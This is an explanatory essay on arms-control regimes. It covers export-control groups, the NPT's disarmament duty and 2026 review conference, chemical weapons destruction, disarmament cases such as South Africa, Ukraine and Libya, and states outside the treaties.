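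UN Security Council Resolution 1540 requires every state to outlaw attempts by terrorists and other private groups to get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also account for and guard the materials used to make these weapons, and control their export, transit and final use. The resolution has no goods list of its own. It refers to materials covered by treaties, multilateral arrangements or national lists, which gives the supplier groups' lists some weight in countries that never joined the groups.

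Some governments objected that Resolution 1540 let the fifteen members of the Security Council make law for the whole world without negotiating a treaty. The resolution requires "appropriate" and "effective" controls, but in practice each state decides what those words mean. States report to a committee of the Council, which can arrange help for a country but cannot punish it. Malaysia took six years to pass its export control law, even though the A. Q. Khan network had used a factory on its territory. The resolution meant that states could no longer use the excuse that they had never agreed to control these goods, but it could not provide the trained customs officers that such controls need.

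### Russia's veto in the Wassenaar Arrangement

All four groups decide by consensus, so one member can block a change that all the others want. Russia has repeatedly blocked changes in Wassenaar since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. SIPRI reports that a Russian veto kept several additions off the control lists. Russia also obstructs the admission of new members, according to a Montenegrin government document cited in The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025). Wasil and colleagues point out that the other members cannot expel Russia, because Wassenaar has no procedure for expulsion and some members would oppose expelling Russia anyway.

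The deadlock is only partial. In December 2025 the members, including Russia, agreed on new wording for the controls on lasers, cameras and seabed surveying equipment, and dropped controls on some temperature sensors that no longer had military significance, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). The controls that other members have added without Russia are largely in newer fields, such as quantum computing and chipmaking, where an outdated list does the most harm.

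Those members have turned to what CFISS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* calls a "Wassenaar minus one" approach. In September 2024 the United States put new controls on quantum computers, chipmaking tools and other goods, and waived the licence for many exports to countries that adopted equivalent controls. The waiver gave American partners a commercial reason to copy the controls. American controls on AI chips, which began in 2022, did not go through Wassenaar either.

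The EU first had to solve a legal problem, because the European Commission could not add vetoed items to the common control list. The EU's dual-use regulation lets the Commission update that list only in line with commitments that member states have accepted, mainly in the supplier groups, and a vetoed item had produced no commitment. Several EU countries put such items on their own national lists, so companies faced different rules within a single market. Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) explains that one EU country may, but need not, require a licence for an item on another's list.

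The EU countries in Wassenaar solved this by promising one another to control the additional items uniformly. The Commission then treated that promise as a commitment they had made as Wassenaar members, as it explains in a *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). The first of these items entered the common list in November 2025, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* (2025). An update that took effect on 20 November 2026 added more equipment for making advanced chips, according to AEB's *Check your material master* (2026), a guide for exporters.

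A smaller group can work well if its members make nearly all of a product. Only a few countries build the most advanced chipmaking machines, and they can largely control the supply without Russia. When many countries make a product, a buyer can get it from one outside the group. Wassenaar had that weakness before 2022, since its members do not include China, Israel and Belarus, which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes as major arms exporters.

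Russian membership has not stopped every group from making decisions. The NSG, which includes both Russia and China, agreed on a technical change to its dual-use list in 2025. Neither country belongs to the Australia Group, which in June 2026 updated its lists and condemned the use of riot control agents against Ukrainian troops.

### Do supplier groups break the promise of peaceful use?

In Article IV of the NPT, the parties promise to help one another with "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge for peaceful nuclear energy. Many developing countries argue that the supplier groups break this promise. The exporters wrote the rules among themselves and meet in private. They can refuse to sell to a country even if IAEA inspectors have found nothing wrong there. The BWC and the CWC contain similar promises, so Iran and others make the same complaint about the Australia Group.

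The NSG acknowledges the concern in its official account, which the James Martin Center reprints, but denies that it wants to deprive anyone of nuclear technology. It says its members have refused listed goods to few NPT parties, and that almost all refusals concerned states with nuclear programmes outside safeguards. Most members also import nuclear goods and must give the same assurances as non-members. As chair of the group, Argentina told the 2026 NPT review conference that the rules support peaceful use by giving governments and companies predictability and confidence.

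The claim about refusals is hard to check because members keep the details confidential. It also leaves out buyers who never applied because they expected a refusal. The suppliers have a better legal argument, because Article III(2) of the NPT requires export controls and in 1995 the treaty's parties, including the buyers, endorsed full-scope safeguards as a condition for new nuclear supplies. That endorsement did not cover the dual-use list or refusals based on a supplier's own suspicions, so the complaint is stronger on those points. The NSG also weakened its case in 2008 by exempting India, a non-party, from the safeguards condition that the treaty's own members must meet.

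## The duty to disarm and what has come of it

In return for other states' promise not to acquire the bomb, the NPT has Article VI, a single sentence of 48 words on disarmament.

| Words of Article VI | What they settle | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| "Each of the Parties" | All parties have the duty, not only the five nuclear-weapon states | What a state without nuclear weapons has to do |
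| "undertakes to pursue negotiations in good faith" | A state must try to negotiate | Whether it must also reach an agreement |
| "cessation of the nuclear arms race at an early date" | Ending the arms race is urgent | How early; the article sets no other time |
| "nuclear disarmament" | Talks must cover giving up the weapons | Any deadline or first step |
| "general and complete disarmament" | Talks must also aim to abolish all forces that states do not need to keep order | Whether states may keep nuclear weapons until then |

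The negotiators knew that the duty to disarm in Article VI was vague. The first joint American and Soviet drafts, in August 1967, had no such article. The superpowers said that the specific obligations India and Sweden wanted would make a treaty impossible. *Disarmament as Politics* (Harries, 2015) describes how the other states gave way. Jorge Castañeda, the Mexican delegate who introduced the wording behind Article VI, called it an "imperfect obligation". Sweden conceded that states could hardly make a legal promise to reach agreements with one another. Most governments accepted the loose wording but expected some disarmament, and the British minister Fred Mulley warned that without it "the non-proliferation treaty will not last".

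### A duty to negotiate or a duty to succeed

In 1994 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons was ever lawful. The court split seven to seven on the main answer, and its president's casting vote decided it (International Court of Justice, 1996). It found that using nuclear weapons would generally break the law of war, but it could not say whether use would be unlawful for a state whose survival was at stake. The judges also addressed Article VI, which the Assembly had not asked about. All fourteen held that states must both pursue negotiations on nuclear disarmament and bring them to a conclusion, which the opinion calls "an obligation to achieve a precise result".

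Christopher Ford, an American official responsible for nonproliferation, rejected that reading in *Interpreting Article VI of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Ford, 2007). He points out that the opinion is advisory and that nobody had argued this question before the judges. The drafters wrote plain commands elsewhere in the treaty, so they could have written "conclude" if they had meant it. A state can also negotiate honestly and fail because another state does not. He adds that the treaty's preamble expects states to eliminate their arsenals under a treaty on general disarmament, after tensions have eased.

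Ford's reading of the text is stronger, since no state can conclude a negotiation alone. But a nuclear-weapon state could still be in breach on his reading. The legal scholar Daniel Joyner debated him in an exchange summarised in Acton, Ford and Joyner's *Decoding the NPT* (2011). Joyner also treated Article VI as a duty to negotiate, but said a state must do so diligently, sincerely and consistently. He argued that the five nuclear-weapon states were in breach because they had negotiated only arms control and not disarmament. Ford replied that the article requires no specific steps. They disagreed mostly about whether treaties that cut arsenals without aiming at zero count as "effective measures". The article's wording, measures "relating to" disarmament, seems loose enough to include them.

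### Why the Marshall Islands lost

The United States tested 67 nuclear weapons in the Marshall Islands between 1946 and 1958. In April 2014 the islands' government took all nine nuclear-armed states to the International Court of Justice for failing to negotiate nuclear disarmament. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the Court's jurisdiction in advance, and the other six did not agree to appear.

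The Court dismissed the three remaining cases in October 2016 without ruling on Article VI. It can hear a case only if the two states already have a dispute, and the majority held that a dispute exists only if the accused state knew, or must have known, that the other opposed its views. The International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 5 October 2016* (2016) describes two relevant statements by the Marshall Islands. In 2013 it urged the nuclear powers to do more but did not accuse them. In February 2014, at a conference in Mexico, it accused them of "failing to fulfil their legal obligations", but Britain was not there and the statement did not mention British conduct.

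The Court split eight to eight in the British case, and the president again cast the deciding vote. *ICJ declines jurisdiction in Marshall Islands nuclear weapons cases*, a note by the law firm Fietta, gives the votes in the India and Pakistan cases as nine to seven. One dissenting judge wrote that the Court had never before rejected a case outright on this ground. A letter to London before filing might have changed the result. In 2017, however, Britain narrowed its acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction to exclude nuclear disarmament cases unless the other four nuclear-weapon states also take part. No court has ruled on whether any state has broken Article VI, and none is likely to soon.

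### What the parties promised one another

The political scientist Scott Sagan suggests judging states' good faith by the commitments they made at the review conferences. The parties hold these conferences about every five years and make decisions there by consensus.

The largest bargain came in 1995, when the nuclear-weapon states wanted to extend the NPT forever. The treaty originally ran for 25 years, partly because American allies such as West Germany and Italy disliked making the division permanent. A majority was enough to extend it, but Indonesia and South Africa proposed tying the extension to a stronger review process and a list of disarmament goals. The Arab states, led by Egypt, also made their agreement depend on progress over Israel's nuclear weapons, as the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, recorded at the time. The parties accepted the whole package without a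 vote. The American ambassador, Thomas Graham, explained that the extension was legally binding, while the accompanying promises were only politically binding (Acronym Institute).

| Conference | Promise | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | A treaty banning all nuclear tests by 1996 | It opened for signature in 1996 but is not in force, because nine states whose ratification it needs have not ratified, including China, Russia and the United States |
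| 1995 | A ban on making fissile material for weapons | Serious negotiations have never begun |
| 1995 | Efforts towards a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction | No such zone exists |
| 2000 | Thirteen steps, including an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate arsenals | The undertaking had no date |
| 2000 | Among the thirteen, keeping the treaty that limited missile defences and bringing START II, a US-Russian arms treaty, into force | The United States left the missile defence treaty in 2002, and START II never took effect |
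| 2010 | A 64-point action plan, 22 points of it on disarmament | New START entered into force in 2011, but no further US-Russian cuts followed |
| 2010 | A conference in 2012 on the Middle East zone | It did not take place that year |

The five nuclear-weapon states gave the "unequivocal undertaking" of 2000 to ease other states' frustration but attached no specific measures to it, according to the Arms Control Association's *NPT Review Conference Finds Consensus, Issues Document*. The other parties had already given up their main means of pressure, the threat not to renew the treaty, when they made it permanent in exchange for only promises.

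The 2015 conference failed when the United States, with British and Canadian support, rejected a plan for talks on the Middle East zone. The 2022 conference failed when Russia alone objected to passages about the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine, which its troops had seized.

### The conference of 2026

Delegates met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026. The president, Vietnamese ambassador Do Hung Viet, circulated a draft early to leave time for bargaining. That draft was 13 pages long, and the last version was eight.

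The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists what Viet took out or weakened. The first draft had called disarmament urgent, criticised the expansion of arsenals, and stated that the treaty's permanent extension did not entitle anyone to possess nuclear weapons permanently. It had also covered a successor to New START, promises not to use nuclear weapons first, and a halt to making fissile material for bombs. The last draft asked the five for "constructive dialogue" that could help future arms control talks. According to the Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026), that draft did not call on them to negotiate on disarmament, which Article VI has required since 1970.

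*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the five nuclear-weapon states worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments, even though they quarrelled over one another's arsenals. The United States also tried to delete support for the test ban treaty, but most other states resisted and the passage stayed. Viet dropped paragraphs on North Korea's weapons and on Zaporizhzhia, apparently because Russia objected, which upset Japan, South Korea and several European countries. A paragraph on stationing nuclear weapons in allied countries was also removed.

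On the last day, countries had still not agreed on a paragraph stating that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The United States insisted on it, while Iran rejected it and wanted the document to condemn the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. Viet could have put the text forward and made one of them reject it publicly, but he instead announced that there was no consensus.

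His choice left room for several accounts of the failure. Viet said that no single state had blocked agreement. The American delegate accused Iran of holding the other parties hostage and said that the United States would have accepted the last draft. Iran's delegate accused its attackers of misusing the conference, and Russia's delegate complained that some delegations had come to settle political scores. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, says American insistence on the Iran sentence was a key reason for the failure. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) puts the Iran war first among the causes but also blames all five nuclear-weapon states for resisting serious discussion of disarmament. It adds that Russia, China and Iran then blocked an attempt to save just the section on improving the reviews. Elbahtimy (2026),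 in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, observed that by the end many of the treaty's traditional supporters no longer much cared whether the draft passed.

The disagreement over the Iran paragraph left Viet with no text to adopt, and Iran and the United States share responsibility for that. The text was weak for other reasons. Even if the two governments had settled their differences, the five nuclear-weapon states would have accepted no new duty to disarm. The main practical loss was a plan for those five states to answer questions in person about their national reports. The next conference is in 2031.

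### The record in numbers

When the NPT opened for signature in 1968, the world had a little under 40,000 nuclear warheads. The arms race that Article VI was meant to end "at an early date" went on for nearly two more decades, and the total peaked at about 70,000 in 1986. By January 2026 it was down to 12,187, a fall of more than four fifths. These are the estimates in Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, the chapter on arsenals in SIPRI's yearbook:

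| | Usable warheads, January 2025 | Usable warheads, January 2026 | Total in 2026, with retired warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,309 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 3,700 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 600 | 620 | 620 |
| France | 290 | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 225 | 225 |
| India | 180 | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 170 | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 50 | 60 | 60 |
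| World | 9,614 | 9,745 | 12,187 |

The world total of nuclear warheads still fell by 54 during 2025, but only because Russia and the United States were dismantling old ones. The number of usable warheads rose by 131. Russia accounts for 91 of these, largely because of a correction to the earlier estimate. The other 40 are estimated growth in the arsenals of China, India and North Korea. Dismantlement is slowing, so Kristensen and Korda expect the world total to start rising soon.

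New START expired in February 2026 with no successor. Russia had suspended its participation three years earlier and inspections had already stopped, but both sides had said they would keep to the limits. Russia offered to observe them for another year, but the United States did not take up the offer. For the first time since 1972, the two countries have no agreed limits on their arsenals. Outsiders have also lost the official figures that the treaty produced.

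The nuclear-weapon states defend this record in different ways. American officials have pointed to the tens of thousands of warheads that the United States and Russia have scrapped. Ford adds that they have done more about nuclear arms than their critics have about general disarmament, which Article VI also covers. France closed its test site and the plants that made fissile material for its weapons, and Britain gave up all its nuclear weapons except those on submarines. China argues that the United States and Russia must cut first because they have far more warheads. The United States answers that all five nuclear-weapon states have duties under Article VI and that it has proposed talks among them.

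The cuts are real, but they are better evidence of compliance in the 1990s than of compliance now. China is expanding its arsenal faster than any other state. Britain raised its ceiling from 225 warheads to 260 in 2021 and plans to carry American bombs on its aircraft. In March 2026 President Macron ordered an increase in the French arsenal, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). When Kimball wrote in June, no nuclear-armed states were negotiating limits, and he concluded that none of the five could credibly claim to comply. Each of the three largest possessors can cite a proposal that another declined, which may satisfy Ford's reading of Article VI, but only if the proposals were serious.

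### The treaty that bans the bomb

Frustration with this record led other states to write their own treaty. Peace and Health Blog's *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice on nuclear weapons* (2026) traces the 2016 decision to negotiate a ban to Article VI and to the court's failure to find a general prohibition of nuclear weapons in its 1996 opinion. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons entered into force in January 2021. By September 2025 it had 74 parties, and another 25 states had signed but not ratified it.

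A nuclear-armed state that joins the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons before destroying its weapons must accept a deadline and a plan for destroying them under international checks. No nuclear-armed state has joined, so the treaty has not removed any warheads. No NATO member has joined either, nor have Japan, South Korea or Australia, which rely on American nuclear weapons for protection. The treaty's supporters hope to make nuclear weapons shameful, as earlier campaigns did with landmines, and some banks and pension funds have stopped investing in companies that make nuclear weapons. Critics in the nuclear-weapon states feared that the treaty would draw countries away from the NPT, but no party has left the NPT for it.

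### Chemical weapons, with a deadline and inspectors

The CWC sets a more exact duty. A party had to declare its chemical weapons within 30 days of joining and destroy them in stages. The original members had to destroy 1% of their main stocks within three years, 20% within five, 45% within seven and 100% within ten, by April 2007. The parties could grant one extension, to April 2012 at the latest. OPCW inspectors stayed at each destruction plant around the clock while it was running. They counted the munitions going in, compared them with the declaration, took samples and watched the process on cameras.

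Eight countries declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, including some 40,000 in Russia and 28,000 in the United States. Both countries missed the final deadline of April 2012, when the United States had destroyed about 90% of its stock and Russia about 62%. Russia had started late because it lacked money, and Americans living near the depots had fought the plan to burn the weapons there. The other parties voted, with only Iran against, to let the work continue if the late countries reported regularly and set new dates. Russia finished in September 2017. The last of the world's declared stocks was an American rocket filled with sarin, which workers in Kentucky destroyed on 7 July 2023.

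The United States and Russia, the two largest possessors of chemical weapons, missed the Chemical Weapons Convention's deadline for destroying them, but the deadline let everyone see how late they were. Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty sets no deadline, so no one can do the same for nuclear disarmament. Washington and Moscow had already decided to give up their chemical weapons, and a similar timetable for nuclear weapons would not produce that decision. Inspectors would also have a harder job because warhead designs are secret, so they would have to confirm that an object was a real warhead without learning how it worked. No treaty has yet required states to dismantle nuclear warheads under inspection.

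Inspectors who watch a state destroy its declared weapons also learn nothing about weapons it left off its list. After Muammar Gaddafi's fall in 2011, Libya's new government declared mustard agent and shells he had concealed. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and 27 sites when it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013. After Bashar al-Assad lost power in December 2024, the OPCW suspected that more than 100 sites might have been involved in the programme.

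### South Africa

Inspectors faced the same problem of completeness in South Africa, the only country to build its own nuclear weapons and give them all up. By the time it joined the NPT in 1991, engineers had melted down the uranium from its six bombs. President F. W. de Klerk did not reveal the programme until March 1993. He then invited the IAEA to go anywhere and see any surviving records.

The agency had to work out how much weapons-grade uranium the country had ever made. Part of its method was to compare the uranium-235 in the enrichment plant's raw material with the amount in its product and waste. For example, 100 tonnes of natural uranium contain 711 kg of uranium-235. If processing it leaves 99.5 tonnes of waste that is 0.4% uranium-235, the waste holds 398 kg and the product should contain the other 313 kg. But if the true share in the waste is 0.37%, the product contained about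 30 kg more, so an error of 0.03 percentage points in measuring old waste can leave enough uranium for another bomb unaccounted for.

The IAEA's first calculations did not quite match the amounts South Africa had declared. Inspectors narrowed the gap using the plant's daily operating records. They also interviewed the staff, traced the uranium from each bomb through the dismantling records, and watched workers make two test shafts in the Kalahari unusable. They found no sign that anything was missing, but could not rule out a small error. Their confidence came largely from how freely the South Africans cooperated.

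South Africa received no special security assurance in return for disarming. Cuban troops were leaving Angola, the Cold War was ending and the government was preparing to give up white minority rule, so it had little left to deter.

### Ukraine and Libya

In 1991 Ukraine had about 1,900 long-range Soviet warheads on its territory and more than 2,000 shorter-range ones. Moscow held the launch codes, so Ukraine could not readily fire them. Ukraine asked for binding guarantees, but the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994 gave it "assurances", a weaker word that American negotiators had chosen carefully. Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect Ukraine's borders, not to use force against it, to go to the Security Council if anyone attacked it with nuclear weapons, and to consult if questions arose. Ukraine also got reactor fuel and money. The last warheads left in 1996.

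Russia, the United States and Britain gave Ukraine security assurances, but none of them promised to defend it. When Ukraine asked for consultations over Crimea in March 2014, Russia did not attend, and in 2022 it launched a full invasion. Ukraine was far from certain to have a working deterrent even if it had kept the warheads, as some people conclude it should have. It would have needed to take control of them, replace ageing parts and find the money, while both Russia and the United States opposed it. The case against the assurances is much clearer, because Russia could break them with few consequences and the other two states had no duty to make it stop.

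Libya had less to give up when Gaddafi renounced his programmes in December 2003. His engineers had assembled only a few small groups of centrifuges, and a bomb was years away. The United States and Britain offered to end sanctions and isolation, and largely did so, but they did not promise to leave him in power. In 2011 NATO aircraft bombed his forces during an uprising, and rebels killed him that October. North Korea's government had already called the 2003 deal a trick to disarm Libya before invading it.

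A bomb might have kept NATO out, but Gaddafi was not close to having one in 2003. Other governments probably care less about that than about the fact that Libya disarmed and was later attacked by states that had welcomed its disarmament. The same happened to Ukraine. South Africa's disarmament lasted because the threats to it were fading. A government with dangerous neighbours will want more than a written promise, and an outside power will rarely agree to fight for a country that is not its ally.

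### Does slow disarmament spread the bomb?

Diplomats often argue that other states will not keep their side of the NPT if the nuclear-weapon states neglect Article VI. After the 2026 conference, the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told the nuclear-weapon states that it was "simply wrong" to expect otherwise (UN Geneva's *Review of landmark nuclear treaty breaks up without consensus*).

This fits the record badly as a claim about who builds bombs. Between 1968 and 1986 the world's arsenals nearly doubled, and well over a hundred states joined the NPT. The arsenals then shrank by four fifths, while Pakistan and North Korea tested their first bombs and Iraq and Libya pursued secret programmes. These governments were worried about India, the United States, Iran or Israel, and a smaller American or Russian stockpile would not have removed those worries. No state has left the treaty in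 protest at slow disarmament. As Harries argues, most members still gain from their neighbours' promise not to build the bomb.

There is better evidence for an indirect effect on how willing states are to strengthen the rules. Brazil's 2008 defence strategy ruled out accepting further restrictions under the NPT until the nuclear powers had made progress on their own disarmament, and Brazil still has no Additional Protocol. Brazil also wants to protect the secrets of its enrichment plant, which may be another motive. Harries notes that some of the loudest advocates of disarmament in the 1960s, including India, were considering a bomb of their own.

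In 2010 the Obama administration limited the circumstances in which the United States would use nuclear weapons, partly to win support for stronger nonproliferation measures. The Hudson Institute's *Tomorrow's Disarmament Debates* questioned whether such concessions would work and warned that they could teach other states to demand concessions in return for cooperating. That year's review conference agreed on a document, but Brazil did not change its position on inspections. One attempt over a few years is only weak evidence of whether such concessions work.

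Faster disarmament could also carry a risk. West Germany and Japan pressed for disarmament in the 1960s while asking Washington for firmer nuclear protection. If cuts to the American arsenal made such allies doubt that protection, some might want their own nuclear weapons.

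## The states that stayed outside and how the regimes treat them

Twelve members of the United Nations are outside at least one of the three main treaties, and Israel is outside all of them.

| State | NPT | CWC | BWC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | Never joined | Signed, not ratified | Never signed |
| India, Pakistan | Never joined | Party | Party |
| North Korea | Disputed | Never signed | Party |
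| South Sudan | Never joined | Never signed | Party since 2023 |
| Egypt | Party | Never signed | Signed, not ratified |
| Syria | Party | Party since 2013 | Signed, not ratified |
| Haiti, Somalia | Party | Party | Signed, not ratified |
| Chad, Djibouti, Eritrea | Party | Party | Never signed |

North Korea considers its status settled. Its UN envoy repeated in May 2026 that the NPT does not bind the country, according to AFP's *North Korea says not bound by nuclear non-proliferation treaty* (2026).

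The number of states outside the treaties has been falling. Global Issues' *Even if Syria Complies on Chemical Arms, Six Others Still at Large* (2013) counted seven outside the CWC in September 2013. Syria joined that autumn, and Myanmar and Angola followed in 2015. The BWC gained Comoros and Kiribati in 2025, and *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* (Prior, 2026) still put its membership at 189 in November 2026. Five of the eight states outside the BWC are poor African or Caribbean countries, which seem to have stayed out more because they lack officials and parliamentary time than because they oppose the ban. The other three are Egypt, Israel and Syria.

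### India

A state that wants a nuclear bomb has a reason to refuse the NPT. Scott Sagan's 1996 article *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* compares three models of why states want one. In the security model, a government wants the bomb because it faces a threat it cannot meet in another way. In the domestic politics model, scientists, officers or politicians push for the bomb because it serves their own interests. In the norms model, leaders want the bomb, or give it up, because of what it says about their country's place in the world. Sagan warned that the security model is too easy to confirm, since historians can nearly always find a threat once they know a state built a bomb.

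India faced a real threat from China, which defeated it in a border war in 1962 and tested its first nuclear bomb two years later. Indian diplomats then asked the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union for protection against a Chinese nuclear attack, but got no firm guarantee. The NPT made India's position worse because its cut-off date qualified China as a nuclear-weapon state.

But the threat from China does not explain the timing very well. India waited ten years after China's test to set off a single explosion, which it called peaceful, and another 24 years to test again. Sagan thinks domestic politics explains the 1974 test better. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi was losing support during an economic crisis, and she decided on the test with a few advisers and scientists. Nobody asked the armed forces how they would use such a weapon. The Bharatiya Janata Party, a Hindu nationalist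 party that had promised nuclear weapons in its manifesto, took office less than two months before the 1998 tests. The new prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, justified the tests on security grounds in a letter to President Clinton, citing "an overt nuclear weapon state on our borders" and China's help to Pakistan.

India's complaint about unequal treatment, which fits the norms model, was probably sincere as well as convenient. India joined the CWC, which applies the same rule to everyone, and in 1997 declared about 1,000 tonnes of mustard agent that it had previously denied having. It finished destroying this stock in 2009. But chemical weapons were easier for India to give up than nuclear ones, because they were much less useful against China.

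The NPT's parties still offer India membership only as a non-nuclear-weapon state. In a United Nations document from the preparations for the 2026 review conference, they called on states outside the treaty to join "without preconditions, as non-nuclear-weapon States". India told the Security Council in 2009 that there was no question of its joining on those terms.

### Pakistan

Pakistan fits the security model best. In December 1971 it lost a war with India, and its eastern half became Bangladesh. The following month its new leader, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, gathered the country's scientists and asked them to build a nuclear bomb. India's first nuclear test, more than two years later, made the project more urgent.

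Pakistan has not objected much to the NPT itself. In 1979 it offered to join if India joined at the same time, and it also proposed mutual inspections and a nuclear-weapon-free zone in South Asia. Pakistan risked little by making these offers, since it could expect India to refuse any arrangement that left out China. But it also had reason to mean them, because an agreement would have removed the nuclear weapons of a neighbour with a much larger army.

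After India's tests in May 1998, the United States offered Pakistan aid and weapons if it did not test in response. Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif was under heavy pressure at home to test, and Pakistan did so on 28 May. Its government has since said that it will not join the treaty as a non-nuclear-weapon state. It has also blocked talks on a ban on making fissile material since 2009, because such a ban would leave India with the larger stock.

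### Israel

Israel began building a reactor at Dimona, in the Negev desert, with French help in the late 1950s. Its leaders feared that the surrounding Arab states might combine to destroy it, and no ally had promised to fight for it. Since the 1960s the government has said only that Israel will not be the first to introduce nuclear weapons to the Middle East. In 1968 Yitzhak Rabin, then ambassador in Washington, told American officials that, in his view, a state had not "introduced" a weapon it had neither tested nor announced.

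The United States initially pressed Israel to sign the NPT. In a July 1969 memorandum, since declassified, national security adviser Henry Kissinger told President Nixon that the United States might have to settle for keeping Israeli possession of nuclear weapons "from becoming an established international fact". Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir reached a private understanding that September. No written record of it has come to light, but Israel stayed quiet about its weapons and the United States stopped asking it to sign.

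Silence helps both governments, because Arab leaders are under less pressure to build their own bombs than if Israel boasted of having one, and American presidents can avoid an argument about laws that restrict aid to countries with nuclear weapons programmes. But Israel could not stay silent if it joined the NPT, because it would have to declare its weapons material and give up its bombs. According to a United Nations record of preparatory talks for the 2026 conference, one group of parties wanted all members to put more pressure on Israel to do this.

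Israel argues that peace with its neighbours must come first and that NPT membership has not reliably indicated how states in its region will behave. Iraq, Libya, Syria and Iran all broke their safeguards agreements while they were members. These violations are a good reason for Israel not to rely on the treaty for its safety, but they are a weaker explanation for why it has never put Dimona under inspection or ratified the CWC, which has a stronger inspectorate.

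### Egypt

Egypt joined the NPT in 1981, partly so that it could buy nuclear power stations from the West. It did not get them, and Israel did not follow it into the treaty. When the CWC opened for signature in 1993, Egypt said it would not sign until Israel joined the NPT. It has held that position for more than thirty years. It has also not ratified the BWC and has refused an Additional Protocol.

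Egypt argues that Arab states should not give up one kind of weapon of mass destruction while their neighbour keeps a worse one. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported in 2006 that Egypt, Israel, Lebanon and Syria cited the regional conflict as a reason for staying out of the CWC. Rogelio Pfirter, the head of the OPCW, rejected this because many other countries in war zones had joined. Lebanon joined in 2008. The Trench, a blog on chemical and biological weapons, still called the Middle East the "hard nut" when Angola became the CWC's 192nd party in 2015.

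Egypt used poison gas in Yemen in the 1960s but denies having chemical weapons now. If that is true, neither staying out nor joining would require it to give up much. Its policy of staying out has not changed Israel's position, but it keeps Israel's weapons on the agenda of every disarmament meeting, which may be what Egyptian diplomats mainly want from it. Sagan's models are less useful here because Egypt is refusing to join one treaty in order to pressure Israel to join another.

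### South Sudan

South Sudan became independent in 2011 and was in a civil war two years later. It could have succeeded to the treaties that had applied to it as part of Sudan, but did not. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *South Sudan* lists no nuclear facilities or fissile material in the country, and the IAEA's *Country Factsheets* show that it is not a member of the agency.

South Sudan's government says it wants to join the CWC. Its ambassador said in 2017 that the country had "no reason to sit on the fence" (OPCW, *South Sudan to Join Chemical Weapons Convention*). OPCW's *South Sudan announces new step in the accession procedure* (2023) reports that another ambassador declared it ready to join. Two years later, the OPCW was still admitting it to the annual conference as an observer (OPCW, *Attendance and Participation by Non-Signatory States at the Thirtieth Session*, 2025). South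 Sudan did join the BWC in February 2023, probably more easily because that treaty has no inspections. A new CWC party must set up a national authority, pass laws and file declarations.

The OPCW sends officials to talk to South Sudan, a reasonable response to a state that is willing but slow. This approach has not worked with North Korea, which did not answer any of the organisation's letters or invitations in the year to August 2025, according to the OPCW's *Annual Report on the Implementation of the Action Plan* (2025).

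### Inspections, trade bans and sanctions

The IAEA inspects some plants in India, Israel and Pakistan. These countries have an older type of safeguards agreement, which covers a particular reactor or shipment of fuel and any plutonium made with it, usually because the supplier insisted. Canada could not insist on this when it agreed in 1956 to supply the reactor that made the plutonium for India's first nuclear test, because the IAEA did not exist yet, so Canada had only India's promise to use the reactor peacefully.

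All of Pakistan's power reactors are under safeguards, but the four reactors at Khushab that make plutonium for its bombs are not. In Israel, IAEA inspectors visit a small American-supplied research reactor at Soreq but not the one at Dimona. The IAEA's yearly finding that safeguarded items in these countries stayed in peaceful use is therefore probably correct, but it does not cover their weapons programmes.

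The CWC puts pressure on outsiders through trade. Since April 2000 its parties may not sell Schedule 2 chemicals, such as the ink solvent thiodiglycol, to a non-party or buy them from one. They may sell Schedule 3 chemicals, such as phosgene, only if the buyer's government certifies that they are for permitted purposes and will not be passed on. As membership grew, fewer countries could sell to outsiders without these limits, and now that the CWC has 193 parties, almost none can. The limits gave chemical companies a reason to lobby their governments to join. The BWC has no such rule. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) agreed in 1992 to stop new sales to states without comprehensive safeguards.

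Sanctions are the harshest response, and governments tried them after India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998. A 1994 American law required the president to cut off most aid, arms sales and government credit to any non-nuclear-weapon state that tested a bomb, and to oppose World Bank loans to it. Japan, the largest donor to both countries, froze new loans. The Security Council condemned the tests in Resolution 1172 and told both countries to stop their weapons programmes and join the NPT, but did not impose sanctions.

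The sanctions hurt Pakistan, which was already short of foreign currency and came close to defaulting on its debts. India's economy was larger and depended less on aid, so it kept growing. The United States soon began easing the sanctions. Pakistan was a major buyer of American wheat, and in July 1998 Congress exempted farm credits so that growers would not lose the sale. President Bush lifted most of the remaining sanctions in September 2001, when he needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan. Both countries promised not to test again, but neither gave up its bombs or signed the test ban treaty. The sanctions may have influenced that promise, although both governments said they had the test results they needed.

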